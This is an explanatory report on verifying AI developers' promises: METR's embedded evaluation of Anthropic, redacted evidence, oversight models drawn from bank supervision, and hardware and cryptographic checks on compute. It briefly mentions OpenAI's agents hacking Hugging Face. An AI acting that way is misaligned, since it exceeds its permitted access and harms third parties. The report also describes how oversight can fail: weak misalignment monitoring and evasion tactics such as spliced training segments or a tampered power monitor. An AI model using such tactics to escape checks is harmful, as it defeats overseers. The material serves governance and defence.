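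METR's most detailed study of Anthropic is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Most of the work came before the new access, since nine of the study's eleven weeks fell before the October announcement. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

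### From internal records to a public report

| Step | Who decides | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Records and staff to evaluator | METR chooses what to request; Anthropic can decline | Whatever METR does not ask for or Anthropic does not provide |
| Evidence to conclusion | METR alone | Whatever a small team has no time to examine |
| Conclusion to public report | Anthropic removes confidential information; METR describes the gaps | Most of the strongest evidence, in the November report |
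| Public report to rival | The rival decides how much to believe | The chance to repeat the analysis |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected at the first step. Anthropic shared data from its training runs and the test scores of unreleased models, and let METR ask researchers what the figures meant. METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. Relying on a company's own scores is reasonable if the company is honest, but METR acknowledged after a 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Evaluators with an employee's access are harder to deceive because they can look up more of the records themselves.

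Fifteen interviews are also unlikely to uncover a secret known to few employees. If 1% of employees knew of a forbidden project and METR had picked its 15 interviewees at random, it would have had a 14% chance of speaking to anyone who knew. With 150 interviews, the chance would be 78%. Even then, an employee who knew might say nothing.

Redaction removed far more. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have read it differently.

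Redaction matters much less for some subjects. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without human control. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report says so. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models, and why, is more useful to competitors, and they need the same evidence to check a promise about the pace of development.

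On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full, unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee. If Anthropic agrees, somebody other than METR and Anthropic will have read the evidence, though rivals still won't see it.

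### What the private versions contained

METR's access to unredacted documents shows how much a rival can miss by reading only the public ones. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but if an agreement had set a limit of two, a rival could not have known from it how close Anthropic was to that limit.

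In October METR published a review of another part of that August risk report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" because it was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR's review, a rival would have had only the public report, and no reason to suspect that the withheld examples were less reassuring.

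Press summaries of a published evaluation can also leave out detail. METR concluded, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A rival should read the original, but politicians and investors who put pressure on a company may read only the summary.

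### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

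METR also considered other evidence, much of it now redacted, and most of the team settled on a factor of about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic said it broadly agreed.

The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that it had. This is probably the clearest case so far of an evaluator giving rivals information about pace that they could not have worked out for themselves.

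Other measures gave much larger numbers, because they measured something else.

| Measure | Result | Why it is a poor guide to pace |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | Staff felt about 12 times faster at their own work | An experiment that is quick to set up may still wait weeks for a training run |
| Code merged per contributor per day, spring 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | More code is not the same amount of extra research |
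| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers only tasks with gradable answers |
| Benchmark index, all developers' models | 1.4 times the earlier rate | Mixes companies that may be moving at different speeds |

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and coarse questions, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The figure for code is harder to dismiss. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces. In one simple model, where code counts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2.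 Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

### Checking a speed limit on automated research

A speed limit on AI-driven research could mean a cap on how fast models improve, a cap on how much of that improvement AI causes, or a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its research. METR's work shows that some of these would be much harder for an evaluator to check than others.

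An agreement might cap the rate of improvement at 1.5 times the earlier pace. The confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to an error of a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. To keep false alarms to 2.5%, the evaluator would have to ignore any estimate below about 2.05, so METR's figure of 1.9 would not count as a breach. A company actually improving at twice the old pace would have a 44% chance of triggering the alarm, and one improving at three times the old pace would have a 99% chance. These odds ignore the modelling choices that moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. Two companies could agree on a method of analysis in advance to prevent arguments about the choice, but the method could still be wrong.

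The lag is also long. METR published its estimate about 13 months after the acceleration began. Anthropic had published partial figures earlier, and an evaluator who stays in the company could update the estimate every month, but establishing a trend still takes several new models. Measurement may get worse too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

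A cap on AI's contribution needs a second estimate on top of the first. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Suppose the pace is r times the old one and a share s of the increase comes from AI. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1), so the speedup due to AI is:

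r ÷ [1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)]

| Overall pace (r) | Speedup due to AI if it caused half the increase | If it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

None of these overall rates would have surprised METR. If an agreement capped the speedup due to AI at 1.5, Anthropic could be well within the cap or far above it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Some definitions would include a researcher using a model to fix a bug, and others would not.

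Checking a waiting period, which Amodei proposes, requires dates rather than rates. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful facts METR had was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. An evaluator who also knew when training ended could subtract one date from the other, without needing a statistical model. If training ended on 1 September and staff began using the model for ordinary research on 12 September, the company broke a 14-day rule by three days. The evaluator would still have to agree with the company on when training ends, and check a sample of usage records to confirm that work described as safety testing was safety testing. A company can also follow the rule and still speed up if its models are good enough once the wait is over.

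### Comparing two companies' figures

A developer that slows down wants to know whether its rival has slowed down too, and it needs comparable figures to tell. Anthropic uses its own index, and if OpenAI reported progress on a different one, a point on one scale might equal two on the other.

Measuring each company against its own past avoids this problem but can penalize a company for having improved slowly before. Suppose company A used to gain 10 points a year on a common scale and now gains 20, while company B has gone from 16 to 24. A has doubled its pace, and B has increased its pace by a factor of 1.5. A cap of 1.6 times the old pace would restrict A but not B, although B is still improving faster. The concern is practical, since Brinsa reports that a relatively slow period before late 2025 may have made Anthropic's later acceleration look larger than it was.

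Even on a common scale, the difference between two estimates is less certain than either one. If each has an independent error of a factor of 1.4, the two have to differ by a factor of about 1.6 before the evaluator can be confident that one company is moving faster. Estimates of 1.9 and 1.3 would be too close. If the same evaluator used the same tests and assumptions at both companies, some errors would be the same for both and cancel out.

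An evaluator embedded at both companies would need to be very discreet. At the strictest of the six confidentiality levels METR (2026) describes, only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by codename. This protects each company from leaks, but it also means the people who know Anthropic's figures may not be allowed to know OpenAI's. Somebody would have to see both sets. That person could then tell each company only whether the other was within the agreed limit, which would reveal much less than the figures.

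### Auditors and the other signatories

Four signatories of the White House Accord (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot early in the year, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The other two, xAI and Nvidia, did not take part. METR has since published tests of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were separate projects with their own terms. OpenAI has said it will follow Anthropic in embedding evaluators, and all six signatories have until 31 December to hire an external auditor.

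An auditor normally starts from a written control, such as a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and checks a sample of cases to see whether staff followed it. An embedded evaluator looks for dangers that the rules may not cover, and so needs more freedom to choose what to examine. The auditor's result is easier to pass on to a rival, since "staff followed the rule in all 60 cases" reveals few secrets. But it gives the rival little assurance if the rule is weak, and the Accord leaves each company to set its own minimum standards.

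Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and is talking to Hugging Face and others.

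A rival cannot assume that "embedded evaluators" means the same thing at two companies. One might give six people access to nearly everything and let them publish their findings, while the other might show a consultant a prepared set of documents and keep the report private. To compare the two arrangements, the rival would need to see the terms of access, which companies could publish without revealing anything about their models.

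### Objections to METR as a check on Anthropic

SE Gyges, a writer on AI, argued in September, before the arrangement began, that METR could not do the job, and raised four objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

The first and most serious objection is that METR's people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

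METR's financial ties are another concern. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which are model usage the companies would otherwise sell. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens Anthropic supplied for its assessment mostly to analyse data. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, but concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to the foundation.

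METR also has only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which gives METR a reason to be polite, and Gyges calls the resulting arrangement a fig leaf.

METR's later reports are the best evidence against the charge that it would go easy on Anthropic. Within a month of getting the new access, METR had called part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said they had not, and announced that the company had redacted most of the key evidence. This evidence of METR's independence is incomplete, because outsiders cannot know what METR saw and decided not to press. Most of the criticism also supported the Anthropic chief executive's own message that AI development was speeding up and needed outside checks. A finding that Anthropic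 had broken a specific promise and hidden the breach would be stronger evidence that METR was willing to criticise the company.

The staffing objection is correct today, and money could fix it. If Anthropic and Accenture spent their $2 billion evenly over five years, all of it on evaluators who each cost $500,000 a year, they could employ 800. But that would make the funding objection worse, because the evaluators' salaries would come from the company they evaluate and from a firm whose business is helping clients use AI. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would fit that principle better.

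A company that revoked its evaluators' access would attract attention, and a rival might reasonably treat it as a warning. Quieter pressure is more of a problem. Anthropic could answer requests slowly or decline the most sensitive ones, and METR would have to decide each time whether the matter was worth a public complaint. An agreement could require a company to give several months' notice before ending access and to publish the number of requests it has refused.

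### Bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks, and Gyges considers the comparison misleading. US law entitles supervisors to examine all of a bank's affairs. A bank cannot ask them to leave, and an employee who corruptly obstructs an examination commits a crime. METR, by contrast, has only the rights Anthropic has granted it.

The comparison is less unfavourable on funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets almost all its money from fees paid by the banks it examines. It does not depend on them the way a consultant depends on clients, because the law requires the banks to pay and they cannot hire a more lenient supervisor. Supervisors also worry about friendships between examiners and bank staff, and a senior examiner of a large bank has to wait a year before taking a job there.

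Competitors also learn little from bank supervision. A bank's supervisory rating is confidential, and even the bank may not publish it. Other banks see only formal penalties and orders. They can tolerate this because the supervisor can force a bank to change, so they have less need to watch each other. METR, by contrast, cannot force Anthropic to do anything, and its main power is to publish.

Legal access does not guarantee timely action either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. An AI company's rivals could not know about such findings unless the law required somebody to tell them. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and related information. A subpoena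 would at least make disclosure a legal duty instead of leaving it to the company's consent.

### Promises that evaluators can confirm for a rival

Embedded evaluators help most with promises about facts that a company records anyway, and least with those about facts that the company may not know or that a few people could keep to themselves.

| Promise | What an evaluator can establish | What the rival takes on trust |
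|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for research | Dates and records of use | That the records are complete |
| Spend a set share of compute on safety | Which teams used which chips | How the evaluator classified mixed work |
| Test a model fully before a decision | Which version staff tested, with what effort | The evaluator's skill |
| Limit the pace of improvement | A rough estimate | The method and any redacted evidence |
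| Avoid a line of research | Whether the records contain signs of it | That nobody hid it |
| Keep weights safe from states | Whether the agreed defences exist | Whether they would work |

For the first three, a short statement from an evaluator could make the promise verifiable to a rival that trusts the evaluator. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic has little reason to invent a breach, so a rival can take a critical finding seriously even if it doubts the evaluator's independence. A clean report requires more trust, because the evaluator may have found a breach and kept quiet. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is breaking its promise, and that an evaluator would find 80% of breaches. If the evaluator would report everything it found, a clean report lowers the rival's estimate to 5%. If the evaluator would keep quiet about half of the breaches it found, the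 estimate falls only to 13%.

A second evaluator could make up part of the difference. If it were independent of the first and equally likely to miss or suppress a breach, two clean reports would lower the chance to about 8%. That independence is doubtful if the company picks both evaluators or if both trained in the same small field. Each developer could instead nominate one evaluator to work inside the other, subject to the host's approval and a duty of confidentiality. The rival would then know at least one of the people behind the clean report, but the host would have to let someone it had not chosen read the evidence it wants to redact.

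## Hardware records and cryptographic proofs of computer use

An evaluator inside a company has to read the company's secrets to check a promise, and a rival then has to trust the evaluator's report. Sealed meters, digital logs and mathematical proofs could reduce both problems, because they might show what a data centre computed while its owner keeps the weights, data and code private. Researchers designed most of these tools for agreements between states, and in 2026 they tried several on real chips.

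Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims to check: the developer did the computing it declared, the declared computing followed the rules, the developer's known data centres did no other large-scale work, and it has no large hidden ones. A developer that wants to cheat will look for the claim that is easiest to fake. If a scheme would expose 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a cheater will build a hidden data centre.

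### A training-run limit, step by step

Suppose developers agree to ban training runs above 5×10^25 FLOP. A scheme based on the designs that Baker and colleagues describe would have four steps:

1. Each developer declares its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors count the chips and return at random to confirm that nobody has moved any.
2. Technicians fit sealed meters that record how long the chips run and how much power they draw.
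3. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and sends the checker a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one.
4. After the run, the checker picks some segments at random, each being the stretch of training between two consecutive snapshots. A trusted facility repeats that training and compares the result with the later snapshot.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer can therefore send the hash of a snapshot without revealing the weights, and the checker will notice if the developer later substitutes another snapshot.

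The facility used in the last step has to satisfy both sides. The checker supplies and secures the chips so that the developer cannot rig the comparison, and the developer monitors the building's connections and staff so that no information except the verdict leaves.

The meters let the checker compare the declared work with the time the chips had available. If 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, they supply 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, and the checker assumes that developers achieve 40% of that speed. A declared total of 1.44×10^25 FLOP would account for every chip-hour.

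But if the developer secretly achieves 50%, the declared work takes only 8 million chip-hours, which leaves a fifth of the time for a hidden run. The checker could assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest developer that achieves 40% could not account for a fifth of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping inefficient developers reach the assumed speed, perhaps with compensation. Competitors would be reluctant to help, since that would make a rival's chips more productive.

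### How many segments to recompute

If 1% of the declared segments are false and the facility checks 300 at random, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false segment. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of false segments.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
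|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run, so the method requires little computation. If a run of 5×10^25 FLOP has 100,000 segments, checking 300 means repeating 0.3% of the work. A facility with 1,000 H100 chips could do that in about five days, assuming 3.5×10^14 useful operations per chip each second. However, the developer would have to store a great many snapshots. It could save fewer, but each segment would then be longer and take more computation to repeat.

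A sample sized to catch false declarations about 1% of a site's work may be too small at the largest sites. On the earlier assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.2×10^28 FLOP in a year. If 1% of its declared work were false, the hidden work could be 1.2×10^26 FLOP, more than twice the limit on a single run. The facility would have to check about 720 segments of the site's work to have a 95% chance of catching false declarations that hide 5×10^25 FLOP.

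Honest segments may also fail the comparison. Baker and colleagues note that results can depend on the model of chip and on small random differences in how chips do the same calculation. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The facility should therefore repeat any failed check before anyone accuses the developer, and it needs the same kinds of chips as the developer used.

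### Ways to defeat the scheme

Undeclared chips are the most obvious gap, because recomputation covers only the work a developer declares. Outside estimates of capacity could miss a site with several thousand chips, and many such sites might carry out a large run together. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips. Inspectors would first establish the chips' locations from declarations or factory records, then use cameras and visits to check that the chips stay there. This requires no new technology, so inspectors could begin immediately if companies let them in.

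A developer can also do exactly the computing it declared but lie about its purpose. It could label answers generated for reinforcement learning as answers to customers, and the facility would reproduce every one without finding anything wrong. To detect the lie, someone would have to compare the declared customers with billing records or check whether a later training run used the answers.

A checker can more easily catch a developer that splits one training run into several that each stay below the limit. If the agreement requires developers to declare the origin of every run's starting weights, the checker can match the hash of those weights to the final snapshot of an earlier run and add together the computation used by both.

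Faked results are harder to detect. A developer could join segments from different training runs and present them as a single run. If 100,000 segments contain only three false joins, 300 random checks have less than a 1% chance of finding one. The checker therefore also needs tests that need little computation and can be applied to every segment, such as whether the weights suddenly jump. The developer might also submit training code that copies in weights computed elsewhere. To make this harder, the checker could choose the starting weights and the order of the training data at random, and test whether each snapshot has memorised the data it most recently trained on.

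Experiments support some of these defences, but Baker and colleagues say that few researchers have tested them and that new attacks remain possible. A random order also cannot work when the model generates its own data during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning. The method therefore works best for pretraining, which makes up a shrinking share of the compute used for frontier models.

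Finally, the developer could tamper with the equipment. It might run a power cable around the meter, add an unmetered generator or alter the chips. Inspectors can look for those cables and generators and open a random sample of the meters. Finding a deliberate flaw in a chip is much harder, because they may have to remove the chip's layers one by one and scan each under a microscope.

### Sensors that separate training from serving

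Inspectors could get useful evidence without access to the code if training and serving a model left different patterns in a chip's electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped to the power supply recorded the chip's current for 23.4 hours as it idled, served a model and trained one. Detection software learned only the patterns of idling and serving, and flagged anything different.

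Kimpson hid short bursts of training among periods of serving. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It needed no examples of cheating, so nobody had to guess a cheater's methods in advance.

That is an advantage over software that learns to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp built such a detector in 2026 and reached 97% accuracy, while Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chips' self-reported measurements. Both detectors did much worse against some disguises they had not been prepared for. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% in one case, and Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to 48–88%, though a second test restored the latter to at least 98%.

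Kimpson's result is promising but comes from a small test. The model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and nobody adapted the hidden training to fool the monitor. The error rate would also be a problem at scale, because one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 alarms an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. A checker might ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them together, since a frontier run uses many chips at once, but this would need testing.

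The monitor also has to learn from recordings made on the developer's own chip. Kimpson found that secretly including about 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one form of training. The monitor then raised no unusual alarms, but it still recognised openly run training, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. The checker would therefore have to control what the chip does during those recordings.

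Measuring how much work a chip did is harder than recognising what kind of work it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. A cheater that matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. When the checker could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9% at best.

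If the 5.9% figure applied to a large site like Colossus 2, about 7×10^26 FLOP a year could go unexplained, enough for 14 runs at the 5×10^25 limit. Power meters would therefore be more useful for checking a cap on a site's total compute than for ruling out a single forbidden run.

Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising ways to prevent training is to limit the traffic between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. If such a group served 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it would send out 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a trillion-parameter model with other groups, it would have to exchange about two terabytes at each update. With traffic limited to one megabyte a second, each exchange would take 23 days.

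Developers can compress the updates, so the limit would need a wide margin. It would also do little to stop a group from generating answers for reinforcement learning, because those answers are as small as the ones customers receive. Scher and Thiergart believe the system would need only slight changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

### On-chip records and network taps

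Security features inside a chip could provide the most direct evidence because they record the computation itself, so nobody has to infer it from power use or network traffic. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed log. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing each other the data. A chip with both features could sign a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data.

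AISI has used an early version of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), the versions for AI chips did not yet support work that spans several chips. They could help check a small test, but not a frontier training run on thousands of chips.

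These features also have a mixed security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

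A separate device is easier to secure and replace. In a design called FlexHEG, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip and checks its work, for example by comparing the chip's memory with the declared task. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Funding has been small by the industry's standards, with grants of $4.1 million in 2024. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in a December 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools for verification were not ready to deploy.

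Network taps copy or log the data that passes between machines. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but these links carry terabytes a second and often use secret designs, so manufacturers would have to modify them. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they reveal less of the computation. Even there, a tap that saved 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

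*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The checker would keep the hashes but not the traffic itself, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. The scheme would expose a secretly trained model if its weights left the site. The checker would still need other checks to decide whether the declared work was permitted.

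### What FlashProve changes

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted facility. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could hash its model, publish the hash, and prove that this model produced a given answer. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

Researchers had begun applying such proofs to language models' answers by February 2026, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). In November, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype with an overhead of about 72 times per chip compared with ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype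 for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Task | What FlashProve needs |
|---|---|
| Commit to the model | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Generate proofs | One H100 handles about 110 tokens a second |
| Store a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on ordinary processors |

Proving every answer would still be impractical for a large service, but a checker could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose the developer sends the checker a hash of each answer when serving it, and learns only afterwards which answers it must prove. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. One H100 could generate all 300 proofs, each covering 1,024 tokens, in about 47 minutes.

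The result also depends on the software being correct. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure. They do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so someone has to check that by hand. The software that generates the cryptographic proofs has no formal guarantee. An error in it should not make a false answer pass, because the checking software is separate, but it could leak information that the proof is supposed to hide.

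Anthropic's own account, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. They would be most immediately useful for showing that a developer serves the same model that evaluators tested. That would reveal mismatches between versions like the one AISI encountered with Mythos Preview. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by FAR.AI, found this use technically feasible and commercially valuable, since developers also want to know whether someone has tampered with their models.

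However, each proof covers only one answer, so a developer could prove every answer it sold and still secretly train a new model on other chips in the same building. FlashProve also covers inference, not training. If proving training had the same 72-fold overhead, proving all of a $500 million run would cost $36 billion. Proving 300 of the run's 100,000 segments would add about 22% to its cost, compared with 0.3% for recomputing them in a trusted facility.

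For this reason, some researchers would start by checking that chips do only inference. That could support a complete pause on training, because any other large-scale use would be a breach. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on this approach alone. Checking limits on training is harder but would let some training continue. That matters for companies, because Amodei's proposals would slow AI development without stopping it.

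### Checks between companies

Baker and colleagues designed their system to work even against a government that might order chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers to conspire. Harack and colleagues make similarly pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that inspectors must check without seeing. They propose that states install special checking equipment in data centres and build a shared facility that all sides have inspected. Two American developers face an easier problem and could probably use simpler tools sooner.

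AI developers buy or rent many of their chips from the same few suppliers, which keep their own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use cloud companies' billing records and logs to calculate the total FLOP each customer used. Cloud companies would report twice a year and share information, so that a customer could not hide a large total by splitting it among several companies. The proposal concerns export controls, but an agreement between developers could use the same records without any new hardware. Reports would have to be more frequent, since the Colossus 2 data center could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

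Shared suppliers are not always neutral. Anthropic could not rely on a certificate from Google's chips to show that Google was keeping its promises, unless an outsider had checked the chips' design. Rented chips in shared buildings may also need separate meters, so that one customer's work is not counted as another's.

American companies could use a facility run by their own government, as long as each company could control what information leaves. The government could also require them to take part. But the facility might hold code, data and weights from every leading developer, which would make it an exceptionally attractive target for spies. Chinese developers would be unlikely to send such material to a building controlled by the US government, so an agreement that included them would need a neutral site that the rival governments all trust.

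Trade secrets also make errors harder to investigate. Routine checks could reveal almost nothing, since 300 pass-or-fail results contain at most 300 bits. But if a segment failed, someone would have to find out why, perhaps by reading the code that gives the developer its lead. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this, because operators could wipe the AIs' memory afterwards. Each developer would then have to trust an auditing model that a competitor might have built.

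### Which promises would become checkable

| Promise | What instruments could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each training run below a limit | Whether sampled work matches the declared total | Undeclared chips and falsely labelled reinforcement learning |
| Pause all training | Whether known chips appear to do only inference | Hidden sites, and answers saved for later training |
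| Serve the model that evaluators tested | Which model produced a sample of answers | Whether the evaluation found every danger |
| Spend no more than a set share of compute on research | The total for each declared use | Research described as customer service |
| Wait before using a new model internally | When the model ran on monitored chips | What staff used it for |

These methods would help rivals most in checking the limit on training runs. At present, rivals can estimate a closed model's training compute only to within a factor of three or more, and only after its release. With sampled recomputation, they could learn whether a declared run had stayed within the limit, even if the developer never released the model. This would require a trusted facility, a reliable list of chips and better tests for faked training, none of which developers have yet.

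A promise to serve the model that evaluators tested could become checkable sooner, because FlashProve already works on a large model and developers have commercial reasons to improve it. These methods would help much less with promises about safety staffing or the security of weights. Chip records could help an auditor estimate the safety team's compute use, but they could not show that its research was useful or that nobody had stolen a copy of the weights.
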